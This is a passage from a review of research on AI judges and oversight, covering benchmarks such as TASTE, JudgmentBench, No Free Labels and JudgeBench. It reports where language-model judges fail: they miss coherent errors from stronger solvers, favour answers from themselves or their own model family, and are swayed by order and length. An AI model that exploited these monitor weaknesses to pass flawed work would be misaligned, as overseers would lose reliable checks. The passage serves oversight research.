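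The researchers' first impressions were nearly useless as a standard, because when one researcher preferred a proposal, another agreed only 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% for preferences that a researcher still held with strong confidence after the discussion. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs that a confident researcher had scored at least two points apart, and limited how often any proposal could appear. They estimate that other researchers would agree with the labels on the remaining 92 pairs 77% of the time.

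They tested 19 models on these 92 pairs, showing each pair in both orders. Claude Fable 5 scored highest, at 60%, and the lowest score was 41%. Only Fable 5's score was distinguishable from chance, and only narrowly. Even that could be luck, because if 19 models flipped a coin for every pair, the best of them would reach 60% about half the time. But Fable 5 also improved from 48% to 60% when it spent more effort on reasoning, and from 46% to 58% in a separate test where it scored one proposal at a time. Those improvements are harder to explain as luck.

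Some of the errors had identifiable causes. Swapping the order of two proposals changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to focus on this. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question.

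Even a recent model, Claude Opus 5, scored within two standard deviations of chance. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) found a similar weakness in choices that arise partway through a project. The 14 models it tested averaged about 51% on research choices and either 58% or 36% on engineering choices, depending on how the question was constructed, so research was not always harder.

TASTE measures agreement with researchers' preferences, which may be wrong. Nobody carried out the proposed research to see which projects succeeded. Before the discussions, the researchers had 90 minutes to read 15 proposals, or six minutes each. A reader on the forum LessWrong objected that this was too little time to form a considered opinion. With more time, the researchers might have agreed more often, since 17% of their disagreements arose because someone had misread a proposal. But more reading time would not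 necessarily resolve the 23% that came from different expectations about how experiments would turn out, or the 21% that came from different views of what makes research valuable.

The results count only partly against Christiano's claim. Models are poor at predicting which proposals experts prefer, and experts often disagree unless someone selects the clearest cases. But the results do not show that judging a proposal is harder than writing one, because nobody measured how often the researchers or the models could write a good proposal.

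### Comparing legal work

The grading method can matter as much as the choice of grader. Graders of legal work often use a rubric, which lists criteria and assigns points to each. The alternative is paired comparison, in which graders must choose between two pieces of work. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods with 51 practicing lawyers and 30 tasks, such as drafting arguments against a legal brief or revising a clause in a client's favor.

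The researchers wanted a standard that did not depend on either method, so they told Claude Opus 4.6 to write answers at three levels of quality, "excellent", "good" and "intermediate", which differed in respects such as precision, completeness and depth of analysis. Each lawyer used the rubric for some tasks and paired comparison for others. The researchers then checked how well each method recovered the intended order.

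| | Paired comparison | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Match with the intended order, all judgments on a task combined (1 is perfect, 0 is no relation) | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Pairs in which the answer from the higher level won | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgment | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

A single comparison was wrong about a third of the time. The score of 0.908 is higher because it combines many lawyers' verdicts. On average, about 17 lawyers compared each pair of levels on a task. If each independently preferred the higher level 67% of the time, a majority would do so about 93% of the time. An overseer who collects only one verdict per answer can expect it to be right about 67% of the time.

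The rubrics performed poorly partly because they missed differences between the answers. When Yang and colleagues compared answers from different levels on one criterion at a time, about three-quarters of the comparisons were ties. Experienced lawyers may have what Polanyi called tacit knowledge, which lets them recognize qualities, such as persuasive force, that are hard to list in advance. These particular rubrics may also have left out the qualities that the researchers varied.

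The lawyers may have succeeded partly because they preferred longer answers. The better answers were usually longer, so the researchers collected 300 more comparisons in which they had reversed which answer was longer. They estimate that about 66% of the lawyers' advantage over chance was associated with length. If that share held for all the comparisons, removing it would leave a success rate of about 56%, slightly above the 54% for rubrics. The estimate assumes that extra length helps a good answer as much as a worse one. Length can also be part of quality, since a careful legal answer covers more exceptions.

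A preference also gives an overseer less information than a grade. *SoK* (2026), a review of methods for grading legal answers, points out that a preference contains no reasons and no score that still holds when the set of answers changes. The review suggests that comparing and grading could be combined, and cites a test on US exams in which a judge that compared answers using a rubric did as well as one that scored each answer separately.

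The lawyers had a median of ten years' experience and could presumably have done much of the work themselves. JudgmentBench therefore shows how to get better judgments from capable judges, but it does not test whether a judge who could not write a good brief can recognize one.

### Where the argument fails

| Task | Is checking cheaper than finding? | What a weaker judge needs |
|---|---|---|
| Factor a large number | Yes | Correct multiplication |
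| Prove a theorem in Lean | Yes, once the solver supplies the formal proof | Someone who can confirm what the statement means |
| Add two 900-digit numbers | No | The ability to add them |
| Show that a program has a bug | Usually | The triggering input and a way to run the program |
| Show that a program has no bug | Often not | A precise specification and a proof that the program meets it |
| Write a legal brief | In time, yes | Much of a lawyer's knowledge |
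| Propose useful research | Uncertain until someone does the research | Judgment on which experts only partly agree |

Many answers are easier to check than to find, and for some, such as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the difference is very large. But checking a long addition is no easier than solving it, because it means doing the sum again, and the same is often true of claims that something has no flaws.

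A lawyer can compare two legal briefs in a few minutes, though writing them would take far longer. That checking takes a lawyer less time than writing does not imply that someone without legal training could make the same comparison.

The premise that AI overseers will mostly face easily checked tasks is the hardest to defend. Wentworth suggests that people's experience of delegating misleads them here, because they tend to delegate tasks whose results they can check. Training could produce the same bias in AI. If Wei's law is right, models improve fastest on tasks that are easy to check, and developers will have the most evidence of good performance on those tasks. There is no easy check for whether a model has a hidden flaw or which safety research to pursue, so an overseer who cannot do the work has to rely on some other source of knowledge.

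## How language-model judges do on questions they cannot answer

Researchers can test how a judge does beyond its own ability by having it answer each question itself, then looking separately at its verdicts on the questions it got wrong. *No Free Labels*, the source of the question about Bob's tax return, reports such a test.

### Agreement with experts

Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with full answers, spending about an hour on each. The researchers added 40 math and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, an older benchmark, and corrected the 15 reference answers that were wrong or badly reasoned. Six language models answered all 200 questions. Experts gave each of the 1,200 answers three grades, marking it wrong if any part was wrong. The researchers left out the 14% of answers on which the graders reached no clear verdict.

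Five of the six models also served as judges. GPT-4o, the strongest, had answered 68% of the finance questions correctly, and the other four between 36% and 52%. In one task, the judge chose between a correct and an incorrect answer. The researchers showed it each pair in both orders and recorded a tie if its choice changed. In the other task, the judge graded one answer at a time.

The researchers measured agreement with the experts by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

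κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A judge that guesses scores about 0, and one that always agrees with the experts scores 1. Without a reference answer, the judges scored as follows:

| Judge | Choosing between two answers: question it got right | Choosing: question it got wrong | Grading one answer: question it got right | Grading: question it got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
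| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.13 |
| Phi-4 | 0.67 | −0.08 | 0.48 | 0.03 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.18 |

If there were no ties, a kappa of 0.78 would mean that GPT-4o chose the correct answer in 89% of pairs, and 0.30 would mean 65%. GPT-4o and Llama therefore recognized some correct answers to questions they had got wrong, but far less often than on the other questions. Phi-4 did no better than guessing. When the judges graded one answer at a time, which is closer to an overseer's usual work, none scored above 0.18 on the questions it had got wrong.

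Kappa can also fall simply because nearly all the answers to a hard question are wrong. This may have lowered the scores for grading single answers, but it cannot explain the drop in the other task, where every pair had one correct and one incorrect answer.

The test may even overstate how well judges recognize correct answers they cannot produce. Each model answered each question only once, so a judge that got a question wrong might have got it right on another try. GPT-4o may therefore have been able to produce some of the correct answers it recognized.

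### Solving the problem again

Zhou and colleagues studied how judges' verdicts change as problems get harder. They used 15 models as both solvers and judges on 4,444 problems from 12 benchmarks, covering math, general knowledge and reasoning about text. Each model tried each problem 64 times, and the researchers ranked the problems by the average share of correct attempts.

Judges accepted fewer correct answers as the problems got harder. Their rejection of wrong answers showed no clear trend.

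The researchers attribute this to judges often working out their own solution and comparing it with the answer, although the instructions told them to look for mistakes in the answer. A judge that made a mistake in its own solution could then reject a correct answer. Zhou and colleagues had another model read the judges' written reasoning in cases where they had rejected a correct answer. On hard problems, it found that the judge had made a mistake of its own in 39.1% of these cases. The remaining rejections had other causes, or the checking model missed the judge's mistake.

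A judge that works this way turns recognition back into recall. A simple model shows why this would affect correct answers more than wrong ones. Suppose a judge always solves the problem and accepts only answers that match its own. Let *r* be the chance that its own answer is right, and *m* the chance that, when it is wrong, it has made the same mistake as the wrong answer in front of it. Then

TPR = *r* and TNR = 1 − (1 − *r*) × *m*.

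If *m* is 0.1, the judge accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 99% of wrong ones on easy problems, where *r* is 0.9. On hard problems, where *r* is 0.3, it accepts only 30% of correct answers but still rejects 93% of wrong ones. On problems it can never solve, it rejects every correct answer and 90% of wrong ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.45. Its balanced accuracy on these problems can't exceed 0.5, even if it never shares the solver's mistakes.

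In one experiment in *No Free Labels*, each judge was given its own earlier answer as the answer key. On questions GPT-4o had answered correctly, its kappa for choosing between two answers rose from 0.78 without the key to 0.86 with it. On questions it had got wrong, its kappa fell from 0.30 to 0.16. Three of the other judges also did worse with the key on questions they had got wrong, and Phi-4's kappa stayed below zero. So on questions they had got wrong, judges tended to do better when they were not given their own answer.

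Developers often tell judges to solve the problem first because it helps on average. In *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) compared a prompt that asks only for a choice between two answers with one that asks the judge to write its own answer first. GPT-4o scored 50.9% with the first prompt and 56.6% with the second.

### When the solver gets stronger

Whether a judge rejects a wrong answer depends more on which model wrote it than on the problem. Zhou and colleagues compared solvers on math problems that every solver had got wrong at least once. Qwen2.5-72B, as the judge, rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a weak solver, but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B, a strong one. Nearly all the judges rejected a smaller share of wrong answers from stronger solvers, and this pattern held in all three subject areas.

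Suppose each solver gives 1,000 answers, of which 600 are correct, and the judge accepts 90% of the correct ones.

| | Llama-3.1-8B's answers | Qwen3-32B's answers |
|---|---|---|
| True negative rate | 0.68 | 0.17 |
| Correct answers accepted | 540 of 600 | 540 of 600 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 128 of 400 | 332 of 400 |
| Precision | 80.8% | 61.9% |
| Verifier gain | 20.8 points | 1.9 points |
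| Balanced accuracy | 0.79 | 0.54 |

The judge removes about two-thirds of the weak solver's wrong answers, but so few of the strong solver's that a user gains almost nothing by consulting the judge. Even if it accepted every correct answer from Qwen3-32B, the gain would be only 4.4 points.

The judge would also mislead a developer using it to compare the two solvers. Both are right 60% of the time in this example, but the judge accepts 66.8% of Llama's answers and 87.2% of Qwen's, so Qwen would appear about 20 points better.

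Zhou and colleagues found that weak solvers made surface errors, such as contradicting themselves or getting basic arithmetic wrong, more often than strong solvers did. In the examples they examined, a strong solver made a mistake early, such as overlooking a case, and then reasoned consistently from it. A judge that looks for inconsistencies will find nothing wrong with such an answer.

Other factors could explain part of the drop. Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B come from the same family, so they may share mistakes. Errors in the answer key also matter more with a strong solver. If 2% of a solver's answers are correct but marked wrong, they make up 5% of its "wrong" answers when 40% of its answers are marked wrong, but 20% when only 10% are. A judge that correctly accepts these answers is scored as wrong. But errors in the key would have to be very common to explain a drop from 68% to 17%.

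Newer judges still have trouble with coherent but flawed reasoning. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on AI-written proofs for Olympiad problems, using proofs that human experts had graded. Average balanced accuracy ranged from 0.77 for Qwen3.5-35B to 0.88 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The four smaller, open models rejected correct proofs about as often as the two leading models but accepted flawed proofs 13 percentage points more often.

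The researchers describe two ways in which a judge comes to accept a flawed proof. It either repeats the faulty step and agrees with it, or notices a gap, fills it with its own argument and gives the proof credit for that argument. In both cases the judge follows the solver's reasoning instead of comparing the proof with an independent solution, which helps explain why a more coherent solver's errors are harder to catch.

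Better instructions helped judges find mistakes in proofs. One prompt told the judge to repair the proof and then reject it if the repair was more than trivial. With a set of 12 such prompts, the open model GPT-OSS-120B identified the mistake in 137 of 140 flawed proofs at least once. But no single prompt was enough to catch them all, and with some prompts the model rejected more than a third of correct proofs. The researchers therefore built a second set and accepted a proof only if at least eight of 12 verdicts favored it. This raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy on one benchmark from 0.76 to 0.85, about the level of the leading models. With better instructions, then, weaker judges can find some of the mistakes they otherwise miss. The experiment does not show whether the judges could have proved the theorems themselves.

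### How much a better judge helps

An obvious response is to use a more capable judge. Zhou and colleagues found that across all problems, models that were better at solving were also better at judging. But the benefit depended on difficulty:

- On problems of medium difficulty, judging improved steadily with the judge's own skill, with a correlation above 0.9.
- On easy problems, judging improved slowly with skill until the judge could solve about 90% of them, and then rose sharply.
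- On hard math problems, balanced accuracy leveled off at about 0.65. On hard problems in the other two areas, more skilled judges did hardly any better, and on hard reasoning problems they scored below chance.

With a strong solver, replacing the small Qwen2.5-7B with GPT-4o as the judge made little difference, because neither raised the accuracy of the accepted answers by more than about 10 points. A good judge was more useful with weaker solvers. On a set of fairly easy math problems, the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 was 10.3 points more accurate than the 9-billion-parameter version, but the difference fell to 2.5 points after GPT-4o filtered both models' answers.

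All 15 models are now old, and results on JudgeBench, a benchmark by Tan and colleagues, show that judges have improved a great deal since. JudgeBench contains 350 pairs of answers to hard questions in general knowledge, reasoning, math and coding. Each pair has one correct and one incorrect answer to the same question, both written by GPT-4o, so a judge cannot tell them apart by recognizing different authors' styles. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) and *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) tested newer judges on the same pairs.

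| Judge | Tested | Correct choices on JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2025 | 56.6% |
| o1-preview | 2025 | 75.4% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 2025 | 80.9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2026 | 70.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2026 | 87.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2026 | 88.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | 93.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, with thinking | 2026 | 94.7% |

The scoring was stricter in 2025. Tan and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and counted the pair as wrong if the judge contradicted itself. A judge that guessed at random each time would score 25% under that rule, but 50% in the 2026 tests. GPT-4o was therefore better than its score suggests, although the change in scoring is too small to explain all of the improvement.

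The newer scores also do not show that judges have learned to recognize answers they could not produce. The answers come from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and a 2026 judge can probably solve most of the questions itself. JudgeBench used to test judges on answers from a solver about as strong as they were, but it now mostly tests strong judges on a weak solver's answers. In the 2025 tests, judges did worse when a stronger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote the answers. Llama 3.1 70B chose correctly in 52.3% of GPT-4o's pairs and 45.2% of Claude's, though the questions were not all the same.

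Tan and colleagues also compared how well each model solved the questions with how well it judged pairs of answers to them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64.6% of the questions and judged 64.3% of the pairs correctly, while GPT-4o solved 54.6% and judged 56.6% correctly. The two scores differed more in some subjects. Claude solved 88% of the coding problems but judged only 64% of the coding pairs correctly, while GPT-4o solved 59% of the math problems and judged 75% of the math pairs correctly. Equal scores don't mean equal ability, because a judge can choose correctly between two answers by luck.

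Li and colleagues found that a stronger judge helps most on problems of medium difficulty. They compared GPT-6 Astra with JEV, a cheap judge from the company TypeSafe that gives each permitted verdict a probability and writes no text. They measured an item's difficulty by how many of 13 other judges got it wrong. On items that all 13 got right, JEV and GPT-6 Astra were both right more than 99% of the time. On JudgeBench, JEV trailed GPT-6 Astra by 29 points on items that three to five of the other judges got wrong, and by 42 points on items that six to nine got wrong.

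On items from several benchmarks that at least ten of the other judges got wrong, JEV and GPT-6 both scored 9.6%. This score is weak evidence of the judges' ability, because many of the labels on those items are doubtful. On one benchmark of factual answers, a person checked 26 items on which both judges were marked wrong and found that the evidence did not support the label for 24 of them.

JEV did about as well as GPT-6 on questions a judge could settle by reading the text, such as whether a supplied document supports an answer. It did much worse on questions that required reasoning, such as logic puzzles, where it was right 68% of the time and GPT-6 was right 96% of the time. Subramanian found a similar difference in one small model, Qwen3.5-4B, which scored 65.6% on JudgeBench when it answered at once and 84.0% when it could reason first. Newer judges may be better at such questions largely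 because they can now solve them.

### Passing on the hard questions

JEV's confidence works somewhat like the feeling of knowing in Hart's experiment. In tests of preference, correctness and factuality, Li and colleagues found that JEV was right on 55% of items when its confidence was below 0.6 and on 98% when it was fully confident. They then built a system that accepted JEV's confident verdicts and sent the others to GPT-6. On 1,610 new pairs, the system sent 31% to GPT-6 and was 0.9 percentage points more accurate than GPT-6 alone. On JudgeBench, which has harder questions, it sent 65%.

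This approach needs a stronger judge to take the difficult questions, and it fails if the first judge is overconfident. Li and colleagues asked JEV, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5.4 whether general responses contained false statements, without giving them a source to check against. The judges agreed with human labels only 54% to 56% of the time, where chance is 50%, yet their average confidence was between 0.91 and 0.96.

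### Giving the judge a reference answer

A judge that cannot solve a problem may still be able to compare an answer with a correct one. In *No Free Labels*, every judge agreed more with the experts when it had an answer written by a financial professional. On questions GPT-4o had got wrong, its agreement with the experts (kappa) rose from 0.30 to 0.83 when choosing between two answers, and from 0.16 to 0.81 when grading one answer at a time.

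A weak judge given experts' answers as a reference can beat a strong judge that has none. Qwen 2.5 7B answered only 46% of the finance questions correctly. When it graded one answer at a time with the experts' answers, its kappa was 0.54 on the questions it had answered correctly and 0.56 on those it had answered incorrectly. Without a reference, GPT-4o's kappas were 0.46 and 0.16, respectively.

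It mattered more that the reference was correct than that a person had written it. On questions GPT-4o had answered correctly, the average kappa of the five judges was:

| Reference answer | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Written by an expert | 0.69 |
| Written by GPT-4o and confirmed by experts | 0.61 |
| None | 0.46 |
| Altered by people to be wrong | 0.21 |

An overseer could save effort by having experts check a model's reference answer instead of writing their own. But using an unchecked reference is risky, because the judges did worse with a wrong reference than with none.

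Subramanian tested references that nobody had checked. GPT-5.6 wrote one short answer to each JudgeBench question, and 14 models of the same kind as JEV compared the proposed answers with it. The 14 models had scored between 67% and 85% without the references. With them, 11 scored between 90% and 93%, about the same as GPT-5.6 scored when it reasoned and then judged the pairs itself. The smallest model improved from 67% to 88%. But on RewardBench 2, where the judge picks the best of four responses, the most accurate of the 14 fell from 87% to 82% when given references.

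The cheap judges did well on JudgeBench because GPT-5.6 could answer most of the questions, so they only had to check whether two answers agreed. This approach makes judging much cheaper, but it does not make judging possible on questions that no available model or person can answer.

### When the judge disagrees with the reference

A reference answer helps only if the judge uses it. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested this by replacing correct references with false ones and telling 13 judges to grade answers against them. For a question whose correct answer was the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon, the false reference named either Jens Lehmann, who is also a goalkeeper, or an unrelated person. A judge that followed its instructions would accept an answer that matched the false reference.

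Many judges did not grade as instructed when the reference answer was false. On a set of science questions, GPT-4o graded 98.5% of answers as instructed when given the true reference, but only 49.8% when given an unrelated false one. Its most common mistake was to reject an answer that matched the reference. Plausible false references caused fewer errors than unrelated ones.

The problem is much smaller in models that reason before answering. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on each of the four sets of questions. Qwen3-30B lost 49.3 points on the science questions without reasoning and 13.8 with it. Asking GPT-4o, an older model, to reason in writing increased its loss on the science questions from 48.7 to 66.2 points, while a firmer instruction to follow the reference reduced it to 34.1.

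A judge that knows the answer may be right to overrule a mistaken reference, and *No Free Labels* reports a few such cases. An overseer should worry more about cases where the reference is correct and the judge is wrong.

Lee and colleagues took questions that a judge had answered incorrectly and used its own wrong answer as the reference. The judges graded about as accurately with these references as with the true ones, even though the true ones contradicted their own answers. This fits the large improvement in GPT-4o's verdicts when it had an expert's answer to a question it had got wrong. Judges seem to resist a reference mainly when they have firmly learned a different answer. In line with this, they followed false references more readily on facts that change quickly, which a model is less likely to have learned firmly.

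### Judges that write the answer key

Some developers have a model write the answer keys and program tests that Wei suggests preparing in advance. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, found that models are much worse at writing such keys and tests than at judging answers one by one.

In one experiment, researchers showed models a list of 15 words and a rule, such as that a word must contain a double letter. The models either judged single words or wrote out all the words that fit. Both tasks were scored by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of accepted words that fit the rule with the share of fitting words that the model found. As Qwen2.5 models grew from 3 to 72 billion parameters, their score for judging rose from 0.60 to 0.77, and their score for writing the list rose from 0.26 to 0.48. The models could see every word and knew the rule, so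 missing knowledge does not explain why they scored lower on writing the list.

The consequences were more serious for code, where models that judged programs fairly well (F1 scores of 0.74 to 0.90) wrote tests that accepted only 19% to 42% of correct programs. The tests often checked for requirements that were not in the task. An overseer that relied on these tests would reject most correct programs, including many that the same model would have accepted if it had read the code.

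Letting the model reason first reduced the gap on the word lists from 0.26 to 0.01 for GPT-5.1. On code, it reduced the gap from 0.27 to 0.10 for Claude Opus but did not help GPT-5.1.

A second reviewer may not notice what is missing from an answer key. When Chen and colleagues planted errors in keys, models found wrongly included answers six to seven times as often as missing ones. A reviewer can see and check a wrong entry but has to recall a missing one unprompted.

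One remedy is to run each set of tests on a program known to be correct, and discard the set if it rejects that program. Before this filtering, the tests rejected between 58% and 92% of correct programs. Afterward they rejected 5% or less, but only 5% to 39% of the sets remained. The researchers recovered many of the discarded sets by running a correct program on the same inputs and replacing the expected results with its output. Both methods require a correct program, which an overseer may not have for a problem it cannot solve itself.

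## When similarity and polish pass for correctness

Judges in Zhou and colleagues' tests caught far fewer of a strong solver's mistakes than of a weak solver's, so their verdicts depended on something besides whether the answers were wrong. A judge might accept answers that resemble its own or that read like the work of a capable model. To test either possibility, researchers have to hold correctness fixed while changing which model writes the answer or which model judges it.

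### Answers from the judge's own family

Lu and colleagues grouped their 37 models into families such as Llama 3 and Qwen3. Most of their results on judging come from 21 models that were trained further after learning to predict text. These models judged their own answers, answers from other models in the same family, and answers from models in other families.

Better solvers were generally more accurate judges. They accepted wrong answers from other model families slightly less often, but more often accepted wrong answers written by themselves or by models in their own family. Verifier gain was smallest when models judged their own answers and largest when they judged answers from other families. Training the Qwen models to reason made them better at solving problems and at judging other families' answers, but they also accepted more of their own mistakes.

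Even without favoritism, a judge can be worse at checking answers from its own model because the two make the same mistakes. Suppose a solver is right 70% of the time and a judge accepts 90% of correct answers. The judge solves each problem itself and accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake. If the judge and solver are the same model and the judge repeats 60% of the solver's mistakes, 77.8% of accepted answers are correct, 7.8 points above the solver's 70%. If a judge from another family repeats only 10% of them, 95.5% are correct, a gain of 25.5 points.

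Lu and colleagues offer another explanation for the small gains from self-judging. Reasoning models may already check their work while solving, which leaves little for a second check to find. The researchers found phrases such as "let me check" and "wait" in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, which did gain something from judging themselves. But such phrases do not prove that a model checked anything, and self-checking alone would not explain why gains across families also shrink as models become more alike.

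To measure similarity, the researchers turned each solution into a list of numbers representing its content and compared the lists. Across 108 pairs of models from different families, judges accepted more wrong answers when the solver's solutions were more similar to their own, and the gain was smaller. Within families, judges also accepted more wrong answers from more similar solvers, but the gains were too small to show a clear trend. The results were in the same direction when the researchers measured similarity by the probability the judge assigned to the solver's text.

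Solver skill could explain part of this pattern. Two accurate models often write similar solutions. An accurate solver also leaves less room for improvement and makes mistakes that are harder to catch.

Gains were also larger for Sudoku, logic puzzles and math problems than for questions about science, social science or common sense. Answering a knowledge question and judging someone else's answer usually take the same knowledge, so a judge from another model family helps only if its knowledge differs.

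### Mistakes that judge and solver share

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) compared models by the answers they choose rather than how they write, and controlled for accuracy. They used 8,707 questions that models could answer from a list of options or in their own words. The multiple-choice answers gave each model's accuracy and its similarity to each judge. Nine judges then marked the free-form answers right or wrong without an answer key.

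Like Cohen's kappa, the similarity measure corrects for chance agreement, defined here as how often two unrelated models with the same accuracies would agree. For example, if two models are each right on half of a set of four-option questions, by chance they would both be right on 25% of the questions and give the same wrong answer on another 8.3%, so they would agree on 33.3%. If they actually agree on 60%, their similarity is (0.6 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333), or 0.4. The full measure also accounts for the probability each model gives to each option.

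Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Controlling for the judged model's accuracy reduced the correlation to between 0.35 and 0.65, but it remained significant for all nine judges. In one case, this preference put two models in the wrong order. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Qwen2.5-7B had scored 41% on the multiple-choice versions of the questions and Llama-3.1-70B had scored 51%.

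Goel and colleagues did not prove that similarity causes the higher scores. To do that, they would need to make a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable.

Choosing a judge from another company may not solve the problem. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers, and found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that accurate models shared more errors, as did models with the same developer or underlying architecture. Combining judges therefore helps less than it would if their errors were independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges provided about as much independent information as two.

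Judges that work differently can make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared ordinary language models with JEV, the judge that writes no text. The language models repeated nearly all of JEV's confident errors. Some of these may not be errors, since the human raters who supplied the labels disagreed with each other.

### Deserved and undeserved self-preference

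Self-preference is a judge's tendency to choose its own answers over those of other models. It can be justified, because a strong model's answers are often better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) separated justified from unjustified self-preference using math, factual and coding tasks with known answers. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of seven other models, and the researchers examined the pairs in which exactly one answer was right.

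When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer to a math problem in such a pair, that choice was correct 96.6% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time. Both figures can be true because a strong model's answer is seldom the wrong one. For example, if a model is right in 960 of 1,000 pairs, it might choose its own answer in 950 of those and in 34 of the 40 pairs where it is wrong. Then 950 of those 984 choices (96.5%) would be correct, but the model would have missed 34 of its 40 mistakes.

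Even the 86% doesn't measure favoritism, because a model that got a question wrong may be unable to judge anyone's answer to it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with a different model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge chose the substitute just as often, its choice had nothing to do with who wrote the answer. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the average probability that a judge would choose a wrong answer over a correct one was:

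| Judge | Its own wrong answer | Another model's wrong answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 18.7% | 31.3% | −12.6 points |
| Gemma 2 27B | 43.2% | 42.3% | 0.9 points |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 62.0% | 42.7% | 19.3 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.4% | 42.1% | 23.3 points |

Across all their tests, Roytburg and colleagues attribute 89.6% of apparent self-preference to the judge's difficulty with the question. That average includes small models that chose their own wrong answers less often than the substitutes. For the two largest models in the table, that difficulty explains about two-thirds of the effect, and the rest depends on whose answer it was.

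The remaining effect could come from the judge solving the problem again and repeating its mistake. To check, the researchers kept only substitutes that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. The results were less precise but consistent with the main ones, which suggests that the judge was also responding to how the answer was written or argued.

Chen and colleagues found that judges chose their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned before giving a verdict. When Roytburg and colleagues applied their control, reasoning helped some judges, but Qwen models often showed more self-preference when they reasoned.

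Judges can favor their own outputs even when the criteria are clear. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked LLM judges whether programs would pass particular tests, then ran the tests. GPT-5's verdicts were 97% accurate overall. But when a program failed a test, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to say it had passed if the program was its own rather than an unrelated model's. The bugs in GPT-5's programs may have been harder to spot, although Pombal and colleagues report that self-preference persists when they control for difficulty.

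The effect was much weaker for simple instructions such as using no commas, where only two of 12 judges showed a statistically clear preference for their own work. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) reached a similar result with four models that revised their own drafts to meet instructions a program could check.

Telling a judge who the author is may also affect its scores. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had models judge selections instead of written text, so writing style could not reveal the source. Self-preference disappeared when the judges were not told the source. Labeling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and labeling it as another's lowered its score, whether or not the label was true.

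### Text that the judge finds probable

If a judge doesn't know who wrote an answer, it could still favor its own because the wording is what it would expect. Researchers measure this with perplexity. A language model gives a probability to each successive piece of a text, and for *n* pieces,

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *pₙ*)^(−1/*n*).

If a model assigns each piece of a text a probability of one half, the text has a perplexity of 2. Lower perplexity means the text was more predictable to the model.

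Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, used conversations in which people had chosen between two models' responses. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its response to another model's, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's.

The researchers then compared how perplexity affected the verdicts of six open models and of human raters on the same pairs of responses. In four of the models, lower perplexity raised a response's chance of winning more than it did with the human raters. For these four, the effect was about the same whether or not the judge had written the response, so self-preference could arise because a model's own text is more predictable to it. But the researchers could not obtain perplexities from GPT-4, which had shown the strongest self-preference. The human raters also chose the response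 they preferred rather than checking which was correct.

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, looked for the same effect between different models from one family. Judges from four families compared answers from all four, but never their own answers. The Qwen judge gave Qwen answers 62.0% of the available wins, counting a tie as half, 16 percentage points more than it gave other families on average. The Yi judge gave its own family 49.7%, slightly less than it gave the others.

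These figures reflect the quality of the answers as well as any bias in the judges, so they don't show by themselves that Qwen is biased and Yi is fair. The other three judges gave Qwen answers 54.4% of wins and Yi answers 42.1%. Compared with other judges of the same answers, the Qwen and Yi judges each favored their own family by 7.6 points. The difference was 8.4 points for Gemma and 3.4 for Llama. Controlling for human preferences did not reduce the effect.

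Text from models in the judges' own family was about twice as predictable to them, with a typical perplexity of 2, compared with 4 for text from other families. When Awuni and colleagues added predictability to their statistical model, the estimated effect of belonging to the same family fell by 61%. They do not claim that predictability caused that share of the effect, because text from the same family may have other features in common that the judge responds to. The judges also reversed their choice in 55.4% of pairs when the researchers swapped the order of the answers.

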